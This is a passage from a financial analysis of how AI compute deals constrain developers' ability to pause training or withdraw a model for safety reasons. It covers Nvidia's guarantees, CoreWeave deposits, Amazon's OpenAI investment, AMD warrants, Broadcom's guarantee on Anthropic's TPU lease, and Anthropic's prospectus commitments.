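If one developer paused, Nvidia would hardly be affected as long as others wanted the chips. If many developers cut back together, rents could fall below the floor at several clouds at once. Nvidia would then lose its share of their revenue and have to rent capacity that few people wanted, while also selling fewer new chips.

The largest of these losses would probably be lost chip sales. Nvidia's data centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. A 10% fall in that revenue lasting a year would cost Nvidia about $43 billion in sales and $32 billion in gross profit, as much as all its remaining commitments to AI clouds. Nvidia has also committed $390 billion to future supplies and manufacturing capacity, including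 $203 billion for its next financial year, and may be unable to cancel much of that if orders drop.

Nvidia would therefore have a strong reason to oppose a general slowdown even without the programme. The revenue share also gives it an interest in how much customers use the chips it has already sold. If developers stopped training but used the same chips to serve more customers of their own, that income could continue, although the developers might order fewer new chips.

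Nvidia's published terms give it no say over when a cloud's customers train or release models. It could still lobby against a slowdown or decline to guarantee the next project of a developer that had paused, but there is no public evidence that it has done either.

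## Paying in advance: customer deposits and investments tied to compute purchases

Anyone who pays in advance has money at risk from the first day, whereas a guarantor such as Nvidia pays only if something goes wrong. AI developers pay AI clouds before they use the chips. Suppliers such as Amazon also pay in advance, by buying shares in developers that have agreed to buy their computing capacity.

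### What customers pay AI clouds upfront

CoreWeave's customers have typically paid 15% to 25% of a contract's total value upfront and the rest monthly. On a four-year contract, that deposit equals about seven months to a year of rent. CoreWeave reports that its average contract grew from four years to five during 2025. If the percentages stayed the same, the typical deposit grew to between nine and fifteen months.

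The deposit helps the cloud provider buy the chips and protects it if the customer later stops paying. In a filing quoted in the unsigned compilation *Wiki/Primary documents*, CoreWeave warns that some customers may become insolvent, and gives OpenAI as an example of a private company that owes it a lot. OpenAI had committed to pay CoreWeave up to $11.9 billion through October 2030. At the usual percentages, the deposit on a contract of that size would be between $1.8 billion and $3 billion.

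Customers who want short contracts may have to pay much more of the price in advance. In July 2026 Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few AI clouds that still offered one-year rentals, and some of these asked for the whole year's rent upfront. That payment could cover the entire cluster, in which case the cloud's return was theoretically infinite because it had put in no cash of its own. At the $6.75 an hour in the earlier example, a year's rent is about $59,000 per chip, which covers the cluster only if each chip and its share of the other equipment cost no more than that.

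The customer in such a deal has financed the cluster, but the cloud provider still owns the chips when the year ends. Customers accept this because chips are scarce. If demand weakened, they could probably insist on paying monthly, and cloud providers would need lenders or guarantors again.

### What the customer can lose

Suppose a developer rents chips for a year at 10 a month, or 120 in total. It can pay monthly, pay a 25% deposit that reduces each monthly bill to 7.5, or pay everything upfront. After three months the cloud provider goes bankrupt, and its unsecured creditors recover 20% of what it owes them.

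| | Pays monthly | 25% upfront | Everything upfront |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid so far | 30 | 52.5 | 120 |
| Value of computing received | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Owed to the developer | 0 | 22.5 | 90 |
| Lost after the bankruptcy | 0 | 18 | 72 |

The developer also has to rent chips elsewhere for the remaining nine months, which costs 90 at the same price. A developer that paid everything upfront pays that 90 twice. A 20% recovery may be optimistic, because lenders with the chips as collateral are repaid before the customer.

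A late delivery costs less. If the chips arrive three months late and the developer's cost of capital is 10% a year, tying up 120 costs it 3, compared with 0.75 for the deposit. The bigger problem is the lack of chips, since renting replacements for three months would take another 30 in cash.

After CoreWeave's construction delay in November 2025, the customer agreed to a later delivery schedule and a later end date, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract (Fortune, 2025). The customer still gets its full term, but newer chips may be on the market for more of that time. Customers that prepay can't withhold payment when the service falls short, as monthly customers can. They have to ask for a refund, and the cloud provider may not have the money if it has already spent it on chips.

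### Prepaid chips and the decision to pause

Now suppose the cloud is reliable, but the developer finds a fault in its own model just after signing. It has 150 in cash before paying any rent. Its normal sales of 15 a month just cover salaries.

Stopping sales costs the company 15 a month however it pays for the chips, because it has either paid the 120 in rent or owes it whether or not it stops, as with the fixed lease in the earlier example.

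However, prepaying affects how long the developer can afford to stop. If it pays monthly, it spends 25 a month during the pause and lasts six months. If it has paid everything upfront, it has 30 left and lasts two months, after which it can't afford the staff to use the remaining ten months of prepaid chips. The difference shrinks as the year goes on. If the fault appears after ten months, a developer paying monthly has 50 left and spends 25 a month, so it can last two months either way.

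### Amazon's $50 billion and OpenAI's Trainium purchase

Suppliers also pay in advance by investing in the developers that buy from them. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new funding, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Most of the money would come from two of OpenAI's suppliers (IFR, 2026).

On the same day, OpenAI committed to use 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, through Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Two gigawatts is about the output of two large nuclear power plants. According to GeekWire, the deal adds $100 billion over eight years to OpenAI's existing $38 billion agreement with AWS. If OpenAI spends the $100 billion evenly, it will pay $12.5 billion a year, so Amazon's investment would cover the first four years.

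This differs from a prepayment because OpenAI doesn't owe Amazon $50 billion in cash or services. Amazon received shares, and OpenAI pays for the computing separately. Amazon expects OpenAI's use of Trainium to start growing in 2027.

Amazon agreed to pay the first $15 billion at the end of March 2026. The other $35 billion was conditional, and Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) noted that without the conditions Amazon was committed to only $15 billion of the $50 billion in the headlines. The published contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), gives three ways in which the rest could become payable:

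- Amazon could buy some or all of the remaining shares whenever it chose.
- If OpenAI reached a certain milestone, Amazon had to buy all of them within five business days of being notified.
- If OpenAI planned a share listing, Amazon had to buy them four weeks after OpenAI notified it, or five business days after the public filing if that was later.

Amazon's obligation would have ended on 31 December 2028, or earlier if the two companies' collaboration agreement ended. That agreement isn't public. If Amazon had refused to pay when the conditions were met, OpenAI could have asked a court to order it to pay.

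The published copy leaves out the definition of the milestone, and news outlets describe it in different ways. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) calls it a technological milestone. Calcbench, citing the Financial Times, says it was AGI. LiFO's *Amazon*, a Greek article that also draws on the Financial Times, mentions the launch of an innovative product.

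OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that AGI wasn't the milestone. The remark doesn't settle that question, because Altman was talking about deals that end at AGI, like OpenAI's earlier one with Microsoft, rather than deals in which a payment becomes due at AGI.

### Whether a delay could have held up the money

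A later listing could have delayed the $35 billion payment. The contract ties it to OpenAI's notice and public filing, not to the first day of trading, so a delay before the filing would have mattered more than one after it.

A delayed release would have held up the money only if the milestone depended on that release. A training pause could have had the same effect if the milestone was AGI or another technical achievement. In either case OpenAI would have kept its shares for longer, so the main harm would have been less cash in the meantime.

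Missing the deadline altogether could have cost OpenAI more, because the contract fixed the share price, at about $688 based on the number of shares and the total amount. If OpenAI's shares had lost 30% of their value by 2028, reaching the milestone would still have obliged Amazon to pay $35 billion for shares then worth $24.5 billion. That is $10.5 billion more than OpenAI would have received by selling them to another buyer. The milestone would therefore have been most valuable to OpenAI when the company was in trouble.

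The earlier formula for the cost of a pause can include this effect. Let M be what reaching the milestone is worth to the developer, and let q be the amount by which a pause reduces its chance of getting there in time. The pause then costs

**(1 − ρ)r − v + qM**

If the amount tied to the milestone (M) is $10.5 billion and a pause lowers the chance of meeting the milestone by 20 percentage points (q), this adds $2.1 billion to the expected cost of pausing. A nearer deadline makes q larger, because even a short pause might cause the developer to miss it.

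Some other conditions could have encouraged caution. Amazon didn't have to buy if certain statements OpenAI had made to investors turned out to be wrong in a way that seriously harmed the company. Depending on those statements, a reckless release that led to major legal trouble might have cost OpenAI the money. Amazon could also refuse because of a "Specified Event", which the published copy doesn't define. The contract allows for such an event to end, so it may be something like a court order or a dispute.

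Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion in July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026). It paid even though OpenAI hadn't listed its shares, which was one of the conditions. LiFO reports that OpenAI hadn't met the other condition either. Amazon therefore seems to have used its right to buy whenever it chose.

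Amazon gave no reason for paying early. It may have wanted to secure February's price before the shares became more expensive, or to help an important customer pay for training. The case is weak evidence that milestones make developers hurry, because OpenAI got the money without reaching one. From August 2026, the instalments gave OpenAI no reason to avoid a pause.

During a pause, OpenAI would owe no payments on the shares Amazon holds in it, but it would still owe AWS about $6.3 billion over six months if its spending is spread evenly, unless the unpublished cloud contract lets it buy less. Amazon's investment gave OpenAI cash to survive a pause, but the purchase commitment that came with it made a pause more expensive.

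Amazon has mixed interests too. It owns about 5% of OpenAI, and a 13% fall in the value of its $50 billion investment would cost it about as much as six months of the extra Trainium revenue. TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* reports that Amazon expects to have to keep its shares for an agreed period after a listing, so it can't easily avoid such a fall by selling. Like Microsoft, it might therefore prefer a delay to a release that could seriously damage OpenAI.

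### AMD's warrants

In October 2025 AMD also tied shares to a computing purchase, but in this deal the supplier gives its own shares to the developer. OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and received a warrant, a right to buy shares at a preset price. The warrant covers up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, so OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for all of them.

The warrant vests in tranches, each giving OpenAI the right to buy some of the shares. AMD announced that the first tranche vests when OpenAI deploys the first gigawatt. The others vest as its purchases grow to 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach certain targets, and OpenAI has to meet technical and commercial milestones. RTÉ reported that the last price target is $600, and that before the deal AMD had 1.62 billion shares outstanding and was worth $267 billion.

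AMD's shares therefore cost about $165 each at the time, and 160 million were worth about $26 billion. At $600 each, they would be worth $96 billion. AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost because the new shares reduce their percentage of the company. If AMD issued all of them, OpenAI would hold about 9% of the company's shares, including the new ones.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is turning GPUs into capital, but questions exist around sustainability* describes AMD's approach as more cautious than Nvidia's investments, because the warrant rewards OpenAI's purchases instead of funding them. OpenAI has to find the money for the first chips elsewhere, although it could later sell some AMD shares to help pay for more. If OpenAI stops buying, AMD loses sales but no invested cash.

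The warrant rewards OpenAI for buying quickly. Suppose each gigawatt unlocked the same number of shares, about 27 million. At $600 a share, postponing the last gigawatt would postpone a gain of about $16 billion. OpenAI would lose that gain if it never met one of the warrant's conditions.

A pause wouldn't necessarily delay the chips, though. OpenAI planned to run finished models on the first ones, so it could stop training and still deploy those chips. The reward for purchases also doesn't depend directly on when OpenAI releases a new model. The reward matters more in a long stoppage, when a careful developer would want to put off buying chips it might not need. The undisclosed technical and commercial milestones could matter too if they depend on how much OpenAI uses the chips.

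The share-price targets also give OpenAI a stake in the rest of the industry's spending. If all developers slowed down together, demand for AMD's chips could fall and AMD's share price might never reach $600. OpenAI would miss out on part of its reward even if it had bought every chip it promised to buy. Under an ordinary purchase contract, OpenAI might benefit from a slowdown that made chips cheaper.

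Nvidia's original plan for OpenAI tied its investment to purchases more directly. In September 2025 it proposed to invest up to $100 billion over several years, alongside purchases of 10 gigawatts of its systems. Tom's Hardware describes the money as linked to future deliveries. If Nvidia had paid the full amount in equal installments for each gigawatt, postponing one gigawatt would have delayed $10 billion that OpenAI might have needed for other bills. A pause would be easier under the warrant, because a developer that never counted on the shares to pay its bills can wait for them.

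## Anthropic's leased chips and Broadcom's guarantee

In June 2026 Anthropic arranged to lease more than 1 gigawatt of new AI chips from a company created for the deal. That company is borrowing up to $34.5 billion to buy the chips. Broadcom, an American company that helps design them, has guaranteed most of the debt.

The chips are Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), an alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. Anthropic had no credit rating, and banks wouldn't lend it this much, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*, which draws on the Financial Times. Google and Broadcom didn't want to hold the chips on their balance sheets either.

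### How the lease works

An SPV called AI XPV Platform borrows from investors led by Apollo, with Blackstone and several banks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, describes the terms in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic has committed to lease the racks, which are cabinets of connected TPUs, for five years. The SPV draws on the loans in about 16 stages and buys the racks as they arrive. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, as in other SPV leases.

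Epoch AI expects the SPV to have drawn about $24 billion by the summer of 2027. The SPV borrows in stages, so its debt stays roughly in line with the number of racks the lenders could seize. Latham & Watkins, Apollo's law firm, describes the money as "committed, certain capital" in *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026). Anthropic therefore shouldn't have to persuade investors again before each delivery, although such commitments usually carry conditions.

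The rent isn't public. If it repays all the debt evenly over five years at an average interest rate of about 6%, it comes to roughly $8 billion a year once every rack is running.

### Who loses if Anthropic defaults

The debt has three tranches.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
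| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Shareholders in the SPV, who take the first loss, have put in about $800 million more, according to press reports cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*.

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The sale proceeds go to the A1 and A2 lenders first, and Broadcom covers what they are still owed. In its quarterly filing, Broadcom (2026) puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion. The exposure rises as racks go into service and falls as Anthropic pays rent.

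Suppose Anthropic defaults when the SPV owes the full $34.5 billion, and ignore unpaid interest and the cost of the sale.

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose | B lenders lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $32 billion | 0 | 0 | $2.5 billion |
| $15 billion | $15 billion | 0 | $4.5 billion |
| $0.5 billion | $29 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion |

In the first case the B lenders recover $2 billion, and in the other two they get nothing. The shareholders lose everything in all three.

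Assuming Broadcom can pay, the senior lenders lose money only if the racks sell for less than $1 billion. Broadcom has to pay if they sell for less than $30 billion, or 87% of the debt. Used chips rarely hold their value that well, so an early default would probably cost Broadcom money. Cape Fear Advisors point out that no filing gives a resale value for the racks.

Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA says TPUs also carry a higher re-leasing risk than GPUs because fewer customers are set up to use them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays a Fortune report.

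If Broadcom took over the lease, it would pay rent and could use the racks or find another tenant. The B lenders might then do better than in a sale, but the published terms don't make clear whether Broadcom's rent would also have to repay them.

Broadcom could afford the maximum payment of $29 billion. It made a profit of $9.3 billion in the quarter to 3 May 2026, and at that rate would earn $29 billion in a little over nine months.

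### What the guarantee is worth

The A2 lenders accept 5.75%, while the B lenders want 8.5%. Epoch AI treats the difference of 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on $24 billion, as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's guarantee. The A2 lenders also get their money back before the B lenders do, and for that alone they would have accepted a lower rate than the B lenders.

If, for example, lenders with the same repayment priority but no guarantee would have accepted 7.5%, then priority would account for 1 point of the gap and the guarantee for 1.75 points, or $420 million a year.

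The upper bound assumes that investors would have lent the other $30 billion without a guarantee at no more than the B rate, but they lent only $4.5 billion on those terms. If few investors wanted more of this risk, the last few billion might have cost well over 8.5%, or Anthropic might not have found the money. In that case the guarantee was worth more to Anthropic than the gap in interest rates suggests.

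Epoch AI concludes from the deal that a shortage of finance is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier computing in the near term. Anthropic announced the wider $50 billion programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and investors put together much of the financing before its revenue surged in 2026. This is good evidence that lenders will fund a young developer when a richer company backs it, but weaker evidence of what they would do without that backing or after a bad year.

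### The data centres and Google's guarantee

The racks also need buildings and power. Five projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for Anthropic. The tenant is Fluidstack, an AI cloud company that acts as the intermediary between the projects and Anthropic. Epoch AI gives the figures for each site.

| Site | Company behind the project | Capacity for computing equipment | Debt |
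| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 megawatts | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 megawatts | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 megawatts | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 megawatts | $3.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 megawatts | $5.7 billion |

TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 have large power connections from their cryptocurrency mining. Per gigawatt, the buildings carry about $11 billion of debt and the chips more than $30 billion. The chips cost more than the buildings and lose value faster.

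TeraWulf's project companies borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% to construct the buildings at Lake Mariner, in New York State. TeraWulf has promised to fund the buildings' completion. Once each building is ready, Fluidstack starts paying rent under a ten-year lease, which it can extend twice, by five years each time. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for running the equipment.

Google guarantees Fluidstack's rent. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or pay a termination fee that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. The guarantee takes effect only when the lease on a building begins, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the building.

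This gap may help explain why, even though Google is the guarantor, lenders charge 2 percentage points more for Lake Mariner than the A2 lenders charge. Epoch AI suggests that the Lake Mariner lenders want to be paid for possible construction delays and for the conditions attached to Google's support. All the Lake Mariner debt has the same protection, so there is no unguaranteed tranche to compare it with.

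Google has backed ten such projects with 2.4 gigawatts of capacity, according to The Decoder. It could owe up to $44 billion if every lease went into default, but it records a liability of $815 million, less than 2% of that maximum. This suggests that Google considers a mass default very unlikely.

### What a pause would cost Anthropic

If Anthropic stopped training or withdrew a model, it would still owe rent to the SPV. None of the published accounts mentions a clause that suspends the rent during a safety stoppage. Broadcom's guarantee protects the SPV's lenders and pays out only after a default, so before any default Anthropic's shareholders would bear the whole cost of idle racks. The market price of the B lenders' notes might fall as a default became more likely, but the lenders would still receive every payment until one occurred.

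Anthropic would owe about $4 billion in rent on these racks during a six-month pause. For comparison, its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and it spent $8.9 billion on computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Because the rent is fixed, it limits how long Anthropic could pause but doesn't add to the cost of each month of lost sales.

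During a training pause, Anthropic could use the racks to serve customers, since the parties designed the platform for both training and serving models. Renting the racks to another developer would be harder, because few companies have software ready for TPUs, and the lease might forbid it.

Fluidstack owes no rent on a building until TeraWulf delivers it, so Anthropic might save money by pausing while buildings are still under construction, if it could postpone their delivery. Postponing racks might also save money, since more than $10 billion of the loans should still be undrawn in the summer of 2027. But the lenders, Broadcom and TeraWulf have all planned around fixed delivery dates, and whether Anthropic has the right to change them isn't public.

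Anthropic would owe far less for leaving its SpaceX contract than for giving up the TPU racks, because either side can end the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts Anthropic's payments under that contract at $1.25 billion a month, so Anthropic would owe about $3.75 billion more after giving notice. If it gave up the TPU racks after one year, it would still owe four years of rent, or roughly $32 billion.

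The rent on the racks couldn't by itself force Anthropic to end a pause. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit lines at the end of September 2026, according to UA.News, enough to cover about 18 years of this rent. A long pause would become financially dangerous only because Anthropic has signed many other contracts.

Broadcom's guarantee, like Nvidia's in Ohio, matters for a pause mainly because it makes a larger commitment possible. Anthropic might not have been able to lease $35 billion of chips without it. If the upper bound is right, the guarantee reduces the interest, and presumably the rent, by at most a few hundred million dollars a year.

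### Whether the guarantors gain a say before a default

The remedies listed in Broadcom's filing apply only "in the event of default by the customer". Nothing in the filing lets Broadcom decide when Anthropic trains or releases a model. Similarly, Google's rights at Lake Mariner begin only if Fluidstack defaults.

However, the filing doesn't define a default. If the TPU lease requires Anthropic to hold a minimum amount of cash, as some loans do, a long pause could give Broadcom rights before Anthropic missed any rent. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its share listing warns about "payment or performance defaults" in connection with a separate Broadcom deal, so Anthropic could default on that deal without missing a payment.

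Broadcom also has influence apart from the guarantee, because Anthropic needs its chips. The prospectus says that Broadcom's roles as supplier and financier create "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to computing. For example, Broadcom could offer worse prices or later deliveries to a developer that became an unreliable customer.

Broadcom would have a strong reason to want Anthropic to keep buying. Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would earn $21 billion of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Broadcom has also made $128 billion of binding commitments to buy supplies, almost all of them due in its 2027 and 2028 financial years. Nearly all of this was for Google's TPUs, according to the Financial Times' sources. If Anthropic cancelled later orders, Broadcom could be left with far more hardware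 than its $29 billion guarantee covers.

A short pause by Anthropic wouldn't threaten much of this. Broadcom might agree to defer some rent, because if Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could have to pay out on the guarantee and lose one of its largest customers. It would have more reason to resist a long pause that led Anthropic to cut its future orders.

Google's interests are more mixed. It owns roughly 14% of Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and Reuters reports that the share listing could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. At that price, Google's stake would be worth about $280 billion, over six times the most it could owe on its data centre guarantees. But Google also sells competing AI models, so it might gain customers if Anthropic paused. If the pause led to a default, Google could also take over data centres that Anthropic had been using.

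There is no public sign that either guarantor has tried to influence a safety decision at Anthropic. The company's stated reason for not slowing down alone is competition, not debt. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but wants any wider slowdown to cover the whole industry.

### Later deals on the same model

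The June deal was meant to be the first of many. Broadcom (2026) and its partners said the platform should support more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028 for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. At the first deal's price, that would cost about $700 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share of that cost, its guarantees would total about $580 billion, or more than 15 years of profit at its early 2026 rate. Some guarantees would shrink before others began, but Broadcom clearly can't back the whole plan on these terms.

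The second large deal relied less on Broadcom's guarantee. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic and its partners announced $63 billion of financing for another SPV, which will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. About $43.5 billion of this is senior debt, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). The remaining 31% ranks below that debt, compared with 13% for the B tranche in the first deal.

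If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom will pay the difference, up to about $43 billion. For example, if the SPV still owed $60 billion, Broadcom would pay the difference between the sale price and $43.5 billion, subject to the cap.

- If the equipment sells for $50 billion, Broadcom pays nothing and the lenders lose $10 billion.
- If it sells for $30 billion, Broadcom pays $13.5 billion and the lenders lose $16.5 billion.

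The junior lenders bear these losses first. They have much more money at risk than the B lenders in the June deal, so they have a stronger reason to ask how Anthropic would pay its rent if it had to withdraw a model.

Together, the two guarantees could cost Broadcom about $72 billion. The rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but has warned that the risk would grow if Broadcom made several such deals within a short time. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, says that supplier guarantees may make loans safer for individual lenders but concentrate risk in the financial system as a whole.

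Anthropic's data centre leases are getting longer too. In July 2026 TeraWulf reported a 20-year lease with Anthropic for about 401 megawatts in Hawesville, Kentucky, worth roughly $19 billion. Anthropic leases the site directly rather than through Fluidstack. TeraWulf said it expected a company with an investment-grade credit rating to support the payments but didn't name it. That company is presumably Google, whose backstop for Anthropic's Kentucky leases is the subject of Brinsa's commentary. Anthropic will owe about $950 million a year for the buildings, and the payments will continue long after the first chips inside them are obsolete.

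Anthropic has committed to a five-year lease worth $125.2 billion for the next generation of TPUs, and the October financing appears to pay for part of that equipment. Broadcom said in its April filing about this capacity that Anthropic's use of it was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". Cape Fear Advisors also apply this condition to the June financing, but the April agreement covers a separate 3.5 gigawatts from 2027. The phrase could be a warning to Broadcom's investors, and it doesn't show that Anthropic may pay less if its sales fall.

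Broadcom had already agreed in March 2026 to lend Anthropic money for lease payments. Anthropic can raise up to $42 billion by selling notes that can convert into Anthropic shares, either to Broadcom or to a financier Broadcom chooses. If the $125.2 billion lease costs the same every quarter, the notes could cover about 20 months of rent, which could make a long pause much easier for Anthropic to survive.

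But the interest rate on the notes rises from its normal 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On $42 billion of notes, this would add about $1.7 billion a year. The holder could also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, receiving about $49 billion of shares for $42 billion of debt. A pause that caused Anthropic to miss the conditions would therefore raise its borrowing costs when it had less revenue to pay its rent.

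According to the prospectus, certain defaults could make much of the lease payable immediately and also limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. In April 2026 Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more in some circumstances. If those include a fall in revenue, a pause that reduced revenue could require Anthropic to deposit more cash well before it missed a payment.

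## Anthropic's compute commitments in its share prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the most detailed public account of what an AI developer owes for computing. Anthropic filed this prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, amended it three times in November, and listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November. Investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus, so these figures are more trustworthy than leaked ones.

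### Why the published totals differ

News reports have put Anthropic's compute commitments at between $417 billion and $900.9 billion. Anthropic kept signing contracts during the autumn, and some of the totals include deals with no fixed price.

The lowest widely quoted total for Anthropic's commitments to all its big partners, $518 billion, comes from a confidential September draft that Reuters saw. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which carries the Reuters report, gives the amounts for six partners. After the public filing in October, MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Tom's Hardware totalled the deals named in the prospectus at $782 billion to $807 billion. Anthropic published its own total, $895.4 billion, on 2 November, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567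 million loss* (2026) lists the largest items.

The table compares the three in billions of dollars. The November column reuses the October figures for Microsoft and the AI clouds Nscale and Lambda, and "other deals" is the remainder.

| | September draft | October prospectus | November amendment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom (leased TPUs) | 161.2 | 161.2 | 161.2 |
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 | 121 |
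| Amazon | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| SpaceX, at most | 84.5 | 120.5 | 120.5 |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| Nscale, at most | Not counted | 44.6 | 44.6 |
| Lambda | Not counted | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| AMD | 20 | 20 | Left out |
| TPU capacity for 2028–2031 | Not counted | 125–150 | Left out |
| Other deals | Not counted | Not counted | About 252 |
| Total | 518 | 782–807 | 895.4 |

About $150 billion of the rise between September and October is therefore TPU capacity that Anthropic has reserved without a fixed price. The November total excludes this capacity and the AMD deal. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) puts such arrangements at another $150 billion to $175 billion.

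The $252 billion of other deals is probably mostly long leases on data centres, like the 20-year lease in Kentucky. Anthropic has begun leasing sites directly under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, and its commitments run to 2045. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total slightly, to $900.9 billion.

*Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), a UA.News article citing Fortune, dates the $417 billion figure to the end of 2025. That date looks wrong, because Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments were only about $55 billion then and it signed most of the large contracts in 2026. The figure is close to the $414 billion that Anthropic owed Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft according to the September draft, but this may be a coincidence.

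### What Anthropic owes for chips it doesn't use

In the September draft, Anthropic told investors that about 80% of its planned spending either could not be cancelled or had to be paid even if it didn't use the services. For example, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 or pay Amazon the difference, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Its contract with Google, which runs to July 2033, has the same kind of minimum.

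Like OpenAI with its Azure commitment, Anthropic might be able to buy less during a short pause and catch up later, unless its contracts also contain annual minimums. The Amazon minimum averages $11 billion a year, so if Anthropic bought nothing during a six-month pause, it would have $5.5 billion of purchases to make up.

Anthropic can leave most of its other large contracts only if the supplier fails to do its part. It can end the Microsoft contract if Microsoft commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, and it can drop capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Nscale bills only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Either side can end $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal if Lambda doesn't secure a building in time. The SpaceX contract is the only large one that Anthropic can leave simply because it wants to.

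*Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), from the investment newsletter AdValorem, reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion came with termination rights or unmet conditions. That leaves about $682 billion, or 76%, with neither. If the newsletter is right, the share that Anthropic can't get out of has hardly changed since September, but the dollar amount has grown by well over half.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less with it than it has committed to spend on compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. If it withdrew a model, customers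 could leave at once and few would have to come back, but Anthropic would still have to pay for its compute.

### Why the bills grow after 2026

Anthropic pays for most of this capacity only as suppliers deliver it, so its bills are still far lower than one would expect from the totals. It spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $22 billion.

Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If both figures count from 30 September 2026, payments would average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest deals alone would cost $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered everything.

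Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate. That revenue would have to grow by more than 70% to match the later computing bills, before Anthropic paid any salaries. Anthropic tells investors in the prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

A pause in early 2027 would therefore be much easier to afford than the same pause in 2029.

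### How long the money would last

On 30 September Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its listing then raised about $79.4 billion, and six companies, including Broadcom, Nvidia and Google's parent Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. If Anthropic otherwise broke even that autumn, it then had about $237 billion before fees.

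The table shows how many months Anthropic's money would last at three rates of payment if the company stopped all sales and its only costs were its computing commitments.

| Computing bill | With $131.8 billion | With $237 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5.9 billion a month (year to September 2027) | 22 months | 40 months |
| $8.9 billion a month (average to the end of 2030) | 15 months | 27 months |
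| $9.8 billion a month (average from October 2027 to the end of 2030) | 13 months | 24 months |

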